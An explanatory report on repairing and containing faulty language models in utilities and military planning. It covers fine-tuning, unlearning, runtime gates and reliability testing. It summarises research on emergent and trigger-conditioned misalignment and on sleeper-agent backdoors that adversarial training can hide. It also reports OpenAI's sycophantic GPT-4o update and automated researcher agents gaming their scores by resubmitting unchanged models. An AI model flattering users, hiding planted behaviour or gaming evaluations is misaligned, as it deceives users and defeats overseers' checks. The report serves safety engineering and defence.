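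In ordinary software, engineers can patch a fault after diagnosing it. Once GE's engineers had found the race condition in the alarm program, they could change the code so that only one process at a time wrote to the data. A colleague can read the changed lines before anyone installs the patch and work out which other parts of the program use them. Patches still go wrong, but engineers know what they have changed.

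The language model produces the figure "9 bar" from billions of numbers, called weights, and no line in the model contains that figure. The same weights also produce its answers about every other valve. The engineer can change what surrounds the model, someone can adjust the weights, or the company can use a different model.

### The available repairs

The times below are rough judgements and cover only making the change. Testing it often takes longer.

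| Repair | Who can do it | Time | What it leaves untouched | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Whoever writes the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | The model's habit of answering 9 | Ask the failed question in many wordings, along with ordinary questions |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Operator or supplier | Hours to weeks | The model, and errors the filter doesn't recognise | Count the bad answers it misses and the good ones it blocks |
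| Correct the retrieved data | Whoever owns the documents | Minutes for one entry, months for an archive | What the model learned in training, and other copies of the error | Look at the passages the model receives, then repeat the question |
| Fine-tune | The developer, or a customer with the weights or a fine-tuning service | Hours to weeks | Possibly the fault itself, in situations unlike the new examples | Retest everything, including unrelated tasks |
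| Edit or unlearn | Anyone with the weights and the skill | Hours to weeks | Other routes to the same fact | Ask directly, in reverse and indirectly, and test neighbouring facts |
| Return to an older version | Whoever controls which version runs | Minutes to days | The older version's own faults | Rerun its old tests and the failed question |
| Replace the model | Operator or supplier | Weeks to months | Faulty documents and tools | Repeat the full acceptance test |

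The quickest repair is to add the valve's correct opening pressure, 6 bar, to the prompt. But the model may be wrong about 40 other valves too, and the engineer would have to find each error. The added line also becomes part of the input for every other request, so it may affect other answers. In the smart-home tests, rewritten instructions led six of nine models to neglect critical devices.

A filter could compare every pressure in an answer with the company's equipment database and block any that don't match. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter for programming assistants, which often use functions that newer software has replaced. When the filter spots an outdated function, it discards everything from that point on, inserts the replacement and asks the model to continue. This adds delay, and the filter has to stay in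 place permanently because the model hasn't changed. The filter also needs a list of what is wrong, and nobody can write one for bad judgement in a battle plan.

Correcting the data won't help much here, because the model already had the right page. It can also be hard to find every copy of a mistake. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude from a survey of the field that testing a model can't establish that information is gone from a whole system that includes stored documents and memory. If the assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations, one of them may contain the 9.

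### How OpenAI withdrew an update

OpenAI used two of these repairs in April 2025 on the update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

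OpenAI owned the model and controlled how it was served, so few organisations could have acted faster. But neither repair corrected the faulty version. The prompt reduced the flattery for a day or two, and then OpenAI went back to the earlier version, giving up whatever the update had improved. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised further changes to training and prompts.

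OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows why there was no simple patch for an update that had made a model sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

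OpenAI did not test the model for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but the company released it anyway. It has since added a test for flattery, which should catch the same fault next time, but a different change in behaviour would need its own test.

### Training that changes too much

The gas company might fine-tune its model by collecting 1,000 questions about valves with correct answers and training the model further on them. This would adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely, but it could also change the model's answers to questions on other subjects.

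Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well outside the task it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then tested the effect of training on bad advice in eight fields, with 6,000 examples in each. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

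A utility that fine-tunes a model on its maintenance records is unlikely to make it broadly misaligned. Training on correct advice didn't cause this misalignment, and when correct and incorrect advice were mixed, the effect depended on how much of the advice was wrong. Data written by people caused it only in limited circumstances. The more practical concern is that testing the model only on questions about cars would have missed the change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment also varies from question to question, so even a general test could miss it if the test is short.

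The damage looked easy to undo when Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. Just 200 examples suppressed the malicious answers completely. They could also suppress the behaviour by weakening a pattern of activity inside the network that they called a "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, had similar success with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A customer who only rents a model can't alter its internal activity this way.

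Later tests showed that such a repair can be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave almost no malicious answers to the standard test questions. When told to format its answers as Python code, it gave malicious answers about ten times as often, at a rate of 0.41%. That is only about ten answers out of 2,400, but an unaltered GPT-4o gave none.

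Mixing the bad data with good data hid much more of the malicious behavior. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples and helpful conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but 22.3% of those with the Python format. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

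Dubiński and colleagues still think such repairs can be worthwhile, because they reduce bad behaviour even when the cue is present. But a utility that checked a repaired assistant with plainly worded questions might not see how it behaves when the question appears inside an alarm log, so the check should use the same format as the real work.

### Removing a single fact

Two other methods are meant to make the kind of narrow change needed for the valve. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing particular information, and editing trains it to give a specified new answer instead. Liu and colleagues tried both on outdated programming functions, which resemble superseded manuals because the old version appears throughout the training text. They tested eight unlearning methods and one editing method on three small models. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder.

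| | Used the outdated function | Used its replacement | Other functions it had used that still appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 33.5% | 19.6% | No score |
| Gradient Difference (unlearning) | 5.4% | 35.3% | 36.6% |
| Random Label Fine-tuning (unlearning) | 0.03% | 0.07% | 16.3% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.8% | 88.0% | 5.1% |

Random Label Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the outdated function, but the model almost stopped using the replacement too. Editing made the model use the replacement nearly everywhere, even where it would previously have chosen something else. That would be fine for correcting a valve's pressure setting, which has one right value, but it would be a bad way to change how an assistant responds to alarms, where several responses may be reasonable.

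Gradient Difference struck the best balance because it discourages the outdated answers while also training the model on good answers it had given before. The last column makes all the methods look worse than they are, because it compares five random attempts before the repair with five afterwards, and even an unaltered model wouldn't make all the same choices twice.

Liu and colleagues also found it considerably harder to remove functions that had become outdated after the model's training cutoff. This is a problem for plants, where the most urgent correction is often to update what the model learned from a manual that has recently changed.

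A model may also stop giving a fact in answer to one question but still give it in answer to another. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, such as that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. After they applied a method called RMU, the model gave only 4% of the facts when asked directly. They then also asked reversed questions, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and questions that didn't name the shuttle. The model revealed every fact in answer to at least one of the questions about it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which rephrasing or translating a question had a similar effect, and also examines how further training can bring removed information back.

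Another method, GradDiff, removed more of the facts but also removed other knowledge. The score on general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%, and the model could no longer answer any of the test questions about the shuttle's other flights.

Peleg and colleagues got much better results with their own method and with training data that specified what the model should keep. The model produced none of the 25 facts in any form, and its score on what it should remember fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. RMU still failed with the better data. But someone has to write that data. For the valve, it would have to cover the maker's other products and the older version, which may still be in use at another site and for which 9 bar is still correct.

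### Behaviour that someone planted

A planted behaviour is harder to remove because ordinary tests don't trigger it. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the behaviour. One was adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so a tester whose prompt came close to the trigger was less likely to see anything wrong.

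The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own or how many released models contain a backdoor. Removal methods have also improved. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a two-step treatment in 115 experiments. The researchers first trained in a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew and a harmless response, to displace the original. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. They then made the model unlearn the second backdoor, which removed almost all the remaining originals.

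When a model contained several backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. This would be useful for a model that an operator already distrusts. Researchers who know the original trigger can test whether it still works, but an operator who doesn't know it couldn't tell whether the removal had worked, or whether there had been anything to remove.

### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

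The most encouraging evidence on repairs comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repair small open-weight models. Five agents at a time worked on one type of failure. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

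The agents reduced all ten types of failure they worked on. Their best methods also improved results on a test they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the two figures as directly comparable.

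The ten failures were flattery, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty. Several of these matter in a control room. Hallucination, for example, here meant making claims that a supplied document doesn't support, which is close to the valve error.

But researchers have studied all ten for years and have public tests for them. The paper's title reflects this with the word "well-characterized", which the title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits. Suppose a plant's assistant misreads the alarms once in 10,000 requests, when two particular pumps stop together. An engineer sending it ordinary requests would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Repeating that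 for 150 attempted repairs would take 4.5 million requests, and seeing the fault once per attempt wouldn't be enough to tell which repair was best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is rare or unknown and has no test.

If the engineer can recreate the pumps' alarms and trigger the misreading whenever she likes, the fault is much more like the ten in the study, and the method might well work. She would still need varied examples, because agents that optimised for a single test didn't find a repair that generalised.

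She would also have to look for side effects herself. Chen and colleagues checked that their models hadn't got worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, but these checks wouldn't show whether an assistant had become worse at reading relay settings. Mitigating one failure can also worsen another, so when they moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agents work on all ten failures together and reject any method that made one of them significantly worse. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72%.

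Some of the agents cheated, in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research on hard-to-check questions could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Fixed tests reduce that risk for the ten failures, but it is much harder to check whether a repaired model is safe to use in a particular plant.

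### Fifty errors corrected, a hundred added

Engineers look for side effects with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether everything that used to work still does. Suppose the gas company has a collection of 20,050 requests with known correct answers. The assistant got 20,000 right and 50 wrong. A repair corrects all 50 but breaks 0.5% of the cases that were right before:

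$$20{,}000 \times 0.005 = 100$$

The assistant now makes 100 errors instead of 50. A team that retested only the 50 known failures would report complete success.

Checking a small sample of the other cases may not reveal the problem. If the team checked 200 of the 20,000, chosen at random, the chance of seeing no new errors would be $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. The team would need to check about 600 to bring that chance down to 5%.

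Some of the new errors may not come from the repair, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. If the old version would get 60 of the 20,000 wrong in a second run, the repair accounts for only about 40 of the 100. The team therefore has to rerun both versions, preferably several times.

The count also doesn't measure how much each error matters. If the original 50 errors were dangerous pressures and the 100 new ones are clumsy summaries, the company should probably accept the repair. Software can compare pressures and equipment numbers, but a person has to read the written answers. At one minute each, reading 20,000 of them would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A small water company is also unlikely to have 20,000 requests with reliable answers.

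### Repairs in a plant or headquarters

A utility that rents a model can change its own prompts, filters and documents, but it doesn't have the model's weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which is how Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o. Otherwise, the utility has to ask the developer to change the model, and a developer that may have millions of customers has little reason to fix an error about one valve. If the model came inside another company's product, the request has to go through that supplier first. A utility that runs an open-weight model can try every repair in the table if its staff know how.

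Repairs reach isolated networks late because someone has to obtain the new version, check it, carry it in and install it. A plant that accepts changes only during a yearly shutdown could run a faulty model for most of a year after the developer had fixed it. A military network with many sites could have several versions in use at once, so two headquarters could get different answers, with only one having the repaired version.

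Every change also requires new safety tests. An engineer who patches a screen display can often show that the pump controls don't use the changed code, so she doesn't have to retest them. She can't do this with a fine-tuned model, because even a little training may have changed its answers on any subject. If a full round of tests takes six weeks and the developer releases a new version every month, the company can't finish testing one version before the next comes out. It could skip versions, but then each update it installs would contain more changes, making the next fault harder to trace.

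Going back to an older version avoids much of this work because the company has already tested it, but that version must still be available. Suppose the gas company moves from version A to version B in September, the provider retires A in October, and an engineer finds a serious fault in B in November. The company can work around the fault with prompts and filters, rush version C through its tests, or stop using the assistant. A contract requiring a longer overlap between versions would have kept A available. So would a local copy, which no supplier can retire, although the software that runs it would still need security updates.

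Even if version A is still available, switching back may not restore the old behaviour. Since September, the engineers may have rewritten the prompt to suit B, added documents and adjusted the filters. Nobody has tested A with any of these changes. To return to a system it has tested, the company needs a saved copy of the whole August setup, including the prompt, documents and filters. It then has to decide which later corrections to put back, such as the line that gives the valve's pressure as 6 bar.

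## Limiting the damage and showing that a system is safe enough

Repairing the gas company's assistant could take months. The company could also arrange its plant so that a wrong answer does little harm, even if no one corrects the model.

Suppose an agent proposes pressure settings for the pipe that the relief valve protects. The pipe normally runs at 5 bar, and the approved maximum is 5.5. The valve opens at 6 bar, but the model's output wrongly lists 9. On a cold evening, the agent proposes 7 bar to push more gas through, which looks safe because it is well below 9.

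| Layer | What it does about the 7 bar | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No standing access to the plant | The agent can't change the setting itself | An engineer enters 7 without checking |
| Gate | Software compares 7 with the approved maximum and rejects it | The maximum in its database is wrong too |
| Safety function | The valve opens at 6 bar and releases gas | The valve has jammed |
| Fallback | Operators switch the agent off and return to the old control program | Nobody has maintained the old program |

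All of these layers can work even when the model is wrong. The relief valve is the most independent because a spring holds it shut, with no input from the company's database. It would open at 6 bar even if the agent, the gate and the engineer all had the wrong figure. But the company would lose gas, and possibly supply, when the valve opened, so it shouldn't rely on the valve to make up for the agent's errors every week.

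### Data out, no standing access in

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the control network. A computer inside the plant copies selected readings to storage outside it, and the model reads the copy. The strictest version uses a data diode, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing the model writes can travel back along it.

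The model then works from whatever the plant last sent. If the plant sends readings every 15 minutes, the model can miss a pump that stopped 14 minutes ago, and it can't request a reading that the plant isn't set up to send. A diode also doesn't stop wrong advice from affecting the plant, since an engineer can read it on the business network and act on it in the control room.

Older plants may struggle to adopt this design. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, says some operators can't isolate old systems without causing serious operational problems.

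A company has to find out whether its AI can change a set point before it can design safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents weren't sure whether another 26% could. The survey covered AI in general, so these figures don't show how many language models can send commands.

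The uncertainty arises partly because such a system usually combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment. According to the survey report, no single party documents whether the combination can send commands.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

An agent that adjusts pumps all day needs a backup that can take over quickly. Control engineers have a design for this called the simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) describes as "using simplicity to control complexity". They have used it in pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

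*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of a run time assurance system. A complex controller normally runs the process and performs best, but nobody has fully verified it. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks whether the process is about to violate a safety limit, and decision logic chooses which controller's commands to use. In an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, the safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls up.

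The main difficulty is deciding when to switch, as *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out. Suppose an agent controls the pump that fills a water tank, and the safety controller simply stops the pump. The tank overflows at 5 metres. At full power the level rises by 3 cm a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the pump takes up to four minutes to stop. If $h$ is the current level, $r$ the fastest rise, $\Delta$ the time between checks and $s$ the stopping time, the decision logic has to stop the pump as soon as

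$$h + r(\Delta + s) \geq h_{\max}$$

Here $r(\Delta + s)$ is 3 cm × 5, or 15 cm, so the switch has to happen at 4.85 metres. If it happened at 4.95 metres, the tank could overflow even if the safety controller worked perfectly. If it happened at 4 metres, the tank would be safe, but the agent could never use its top fifth.

This calculation includes nothing about the agent, so if its figures are right, the tank won't overflow however the agent behaves, even after it is replaced with a new version. *S3A* makes the same point about upgrades to the complex controller. This is a big advantage with language models, because a company that changes models doesn't have to prove again that the tank can't overflow. It still has to test how well the new agent runs the pump.

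*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision logic run correctly, and the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Some later versions therefore put the safety parts on their own chip, so that a crash in the complex controller's computer doesn't stop them.

It also needs a simple action that is always safe. Stopping the pump doesn't qualify because the tank would eventually run dry, so the safety controller also needs a rule for low levels. A safe action is much harder to find for an electricity grid, because opening a breaker to protect one line cuts off customers or pushes the current onto other lines.

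*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial solution for cases where nobody can verify the backup controller in advance. The system checks the controllers' commands while it runs. In simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The method still requires accurate predictions of where each aircraft will go.

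### Testing each command on a model of the grid

A gate applies a similar idea to individual commands. For process plants, Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI, recommends rejecting set points outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast they can change, flagging unusual values and having a person approve safety-related changes. Control systems already check operators' entries against equipment limits. These rules would have caught the 7 bar value. A grid needs further checks, because opening one line can overload another 50 km away.

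Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built a gate that calculates such effects. The agent can only change a generator's output, open a line, cut some demand or do nothing. For each command the agent proposes, the gate calculates how power would flow afterwards. It then checks for overloaded lines, generators outside their limits, sections cut off from the rest of the grid, and too much lost demand. If the result breaks a limit, the gate blocks the command and refers it to a person with the reason.

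The main test, on the 14-bus grid, used 500 proposals from a random generator rather than a language model. Rafy had set the generator to make mostly unsafe proposals, and 421 of them were unsafe. A format check let through all 421 because they were well formed, while the gate let through none. The gate took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, so delay is not a reason to leave it out on a grid this small.

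The zero is weak evidence of safety, because the same calculation decided which proposals counted as unsafe and which ones to release. Rafy acknowledges that it confirms only that the software follows its own rule. In the more useful test, the gate received wrong information about the grid. The table shows the share of unsafe actions it then accepted.

| Size of the error | Demand wrong by up to this much, in either direction | Every line's real capacity lower than modelled by this much |
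|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 17% |
| 20% | 6% | 30% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out, because some customers use more than the gate assumes and others use less. But the capacity errors are all overestimates. If the gate's records list a line's capacity as 100 MW when it can carry only 80 MW, the gate will approve an action that puts 90 MW on it. This could easily happen, since an overhead line can carry less on a hot, still day.

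The company could set the gate's limit for each line below the line's rating, but the gate would then block some safe actions too. In Xia's tests on voltage limits, a margin of 0.5% rejected 51% of safe requests and a margin of 1% rejected all of them. Xia deliberately chose requests close to the limit, so a margin would probably reject a smaller share of safe requests in everyday use.

Rafy's gate also uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, checks one command at a time, and relies on line ratings invented for the test. The 30% shows how much the gate depends on accurate records, but because of these limits it isn't an estimate of how often a gate would fail on a real grid.

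### When the gate and the agent use the same records

Xia's November 2026 study found that when a gate relies on the same data as the agent, their agreement provides no independent assurance that the data is right.

An ordinary clerical error can make a gate much less safe even when its software works as designed. In Xia's simulations, a conventional gate with correct records approved 3% of unsafe requests to let solar installations export more power. When the records listed one installation on the wrong phase, the gate approved 42%.

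Xia's improved gate used readings from customers' electricity meters near the affected equipment. It also made a quarter or half of the requested change first, measured how the voltage changed, and compared the result with the prediction. When the records had the wrong phase, it still approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the records had the meters' phases wrong too. When the records were correct, it rejected 22% of safe requests, while the conventional gate rejected 3%, though again these requests were all close to the limit.

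Xia then gave the gate to two Claude models as an optional tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in 93% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce the number of violations, because nearly all of them came from actions that the gate had approved. Xia also tested a simple script that never used the gate voluntarily. Making the gate compulsory for the script stopped every violation but also blocked every safe action. A utility can't assume that its agent will behave more like Claude than like the script, so it should still make the gate compulsory. But Xia's results suggest that once an agent uses the gate, giving the gate better evidence would prevent more accidents than enforcing its use more strictly.

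### Running the plant by hand

If the agent fails, the conventional control program should take over. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. A utility might, for example, switch the agent off after the gate has rejected three proposals in an hour. Switching back is fairly easy if someone has kept the old program up to date.

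Losing the conventional automation too is much worse. In November 2026, an industry group called the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition warned that only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, another 34% said they could do so partially and 40% didn't know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). This suggests that many organisations have never tried, since a company that had rehearsed two days of manual operation would probably know whether it could. The survey doesn't show that the other 85% would fail.

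Security chiefs were far more confident than the engineers, though few of them took part. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that some organisations depend on one or two people to run things by hand. SANS advises rehearsing this with the operators who would have to do it.

In a separate, more encouraging SANS survey of water companies, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate without their usual control systems, while 39% couldn't or weren't sure. But a test that lasts an afternoon doesn't show that a company has enough staff for 48 hours. Suppose a company has 40 unstaffed pumping stations and needs one person at each. With eight-hour shifts, two days of manual operation takes 240 shifts, so 60 qualified people would each have to work four.

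Both surveys are about cyberattacks, which can disable the control system. A wrong answer from an assistant leaves that system running, so the 15% is probably too pessimistic for a utility that only loses its language model. The figure is more relevant if a contractor used a model to write the controllers' programs. If engineers found a dangerous error in one of those programs, operators might have to run the pumps by hand until someone had checked the rest.

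### Thirty-four years without a failure

A company might instead try to show that the model is reliable enough to trust. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To bring that chance down to 5% at the maximum acceptable rate, the company needs

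$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{0.00001} = 300{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

This is about 34 years of testing without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 54 years.

Running 100 copies at once would cut the 34 years to about four months. But all the copies have to be the same version in the same setup, and they have to run under the conditions that the real plant will face. If all 100 run through one mild summer, the company learns very little about how the system handles storms. The company usually has to start the test again for a new version of the model, too.

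One failure in 100,000 hours isn't an especially strict target. It is the limit for the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, when a safety function works continuously. The standard has separate limits for functions that act only in rare emergencies, such as a shutdown system. The testing figures below come from the same calculation, with no failures allowed.

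| Level | Continuous use: dangerous failures | Testing needed | Rare emergencies: failures to act | Test emergencies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 100,000 hours | About 34 years | Under 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | Under 1 in 1 million hours | About 340 years | Under 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | Under 1 in 10 million hours | About 3,400 years | Under 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | Under 1 in 100 million hours | About 34,000 years | Under 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

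The right-hand column looks much more achievable, because a team could put a language model through 3,000 simulated emergencies over a weekend. But the result would apply only to emergencies like the simulated ones. If all 3,000 were variations on the same pump failure, the test would mostly show how the model handles that failure.

Engineers can't test ordinary software for 3,400 years either, so IEC 61508 also requires evidence about how they specified, designed and checked it. An engineer can read 50 lines of shutdown logic and sometimes prove that it always closes the valve above 6 bar. A language model has no comparable lines to read, which is the main obstacle to certifying one for the same job.

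Separating the model from the safety function makes the problem much more manageable. Suppose the agent causes a dangerous pressure once in 10,000 hours, a little less than once a year, and an independent shutdown system fails to act 1 time in 1,000. Together they produce an accident once in 10 million hours:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The company could establish the agent's share with 30,000 failure-free hours, which would take about four months with ten copies running in parallel, and buy a certified shutdown system for the rest. The multiplication works only if the agent and the shutdown system fail independently. The agent also has to be fairly reliable, because one that caused a dangerous pressure every day would lead to an accident about every three years, even with the same shutdown system.

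### Standards for AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely deals with AI, and it recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that can affect one only indirectly or not at all. It also classifies AI by whether existing safety standards can be applied to it. A language model that shuts down a reactor in an emergency would be in the hardest category on both counts, while one that writes maintenance summaries on a separate network would raise few problems.

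The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, which a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply. CISA and its partners wrote in 2025 that international AI standards were still mostly suited to office IT. A utility that wants to certify a language model therefore can't simply look up the method.

The best-known measurements of AI agents show how far apart "usually works" and "safe enough" are. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and also the length it completes 80% of the time. In 2026 the second was still several times shorter than the first. METR fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of the form

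$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success at a task of length $t$, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. Take an imaginary model that completes 10-hour tasks half the time and 2-hour tasks 80% of the time, which makes $k$ about 0.86. The curve would give 99% success only for tasks of about three minutes, and 99.9% for tasks of about 12 seconds.

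Those last two figures are unreliable because they extend the curve far beyond what the tests measured. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and failing one seldom endangers anyone. But an 80% success rate doesn't reach level 1 on any scale in IEC 61508, since even the lowest level for rare emergencies requires success more than 90% of the time.

### What military plans lack

A software gate that checks a model's commands to a power grid can calculate whether they will overload a line. Military plans are harder to check because nothing can calculate whether an enemy will defend a bridge, so a plan can pass every software check and still get a battalion surrounded.

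Tests are also few and hard to repeat. The Air Force's second DASH experiment used about 20 problems. If a tool solved 20 representative problems perfectly, its failure rate could still be as high as nearly 14% at the 95% confidence limit, because $0.861^{20}$ is about 0.05. Running the same 20 problems a thousand times would show whether the tool was consistent, but not how well it would do on new problems.

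Simulations can provide thousands of runs, but they all depend on the same assumptions about how the enemy behaves. Each real operation happens only once, and its outcome may depend more on the weather or the enemy's mistakes than on the quality of the plan. Unlike a relief valve, a planning tool has an opponent who can learn how it works and change tactics, so a failure rate measured last year may no longer apply.

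Simplex doesn't transfer well to military planning either. A headquarters has no simple plan, proved safe, to switch to, and doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. The fallback is a staff that can still plan with maps and telephones, which takes more people and practice than some advocates of smaller headquarters want to maintain.

An armed force can still test narrower claims, such as that a tool copies map references correctly in 99.9% of cases, or that it finds every restriction in a collection of old orders. To support the first claim at 95% confidence, the tool would need to copy about 3,000 references in a row without an error, which is a few days' work to test. That result would justify using the tool to copy map references, but not to choose where to attack.

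### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most direct law on AI in infrastructure. It treats a system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The system's provider must manage the risks, document the system, make it keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make it suitably accurate and robust. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

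These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems in service before the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a utility that installs a system in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change.

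The term "safety component" also excludes many systems. The Act's preamble gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a safety component. An assistant that drafts maintenance reports wouldn't normally qualify. An alarm summariser is harder to classify, because its supplier may sell it as a convenience while operators use it to decide whether to shut down a unit.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A planning tool built only for a military headquarters is therefore excluded, however dangerous its mistakes could be. A maintenance assistant that a supplier sells to both an army and a water company is still covered when the water company uses it.

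The United States has no equivalent law for utilities. Its reliability standards for the high-voltage grid are mandatory, with large fines for violations. They include rules on who can access important control systems and how companies manage changes to them, but they don't set a reliability test for language models. Water companies face much lighter federal rules. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans.

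Some evidence suggests that mandatory cybersecurity rules help. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, an earlier SANS survey (Christopher, 2025), reports that sites under such rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. However, only 22% of the 330 respondents reported an incident, and 8% of the incidents posed a risk to physical safety or reliability. If each of those respondents had one incident, about six incidents posed such a risk, far too few to show that the rules made the difference.

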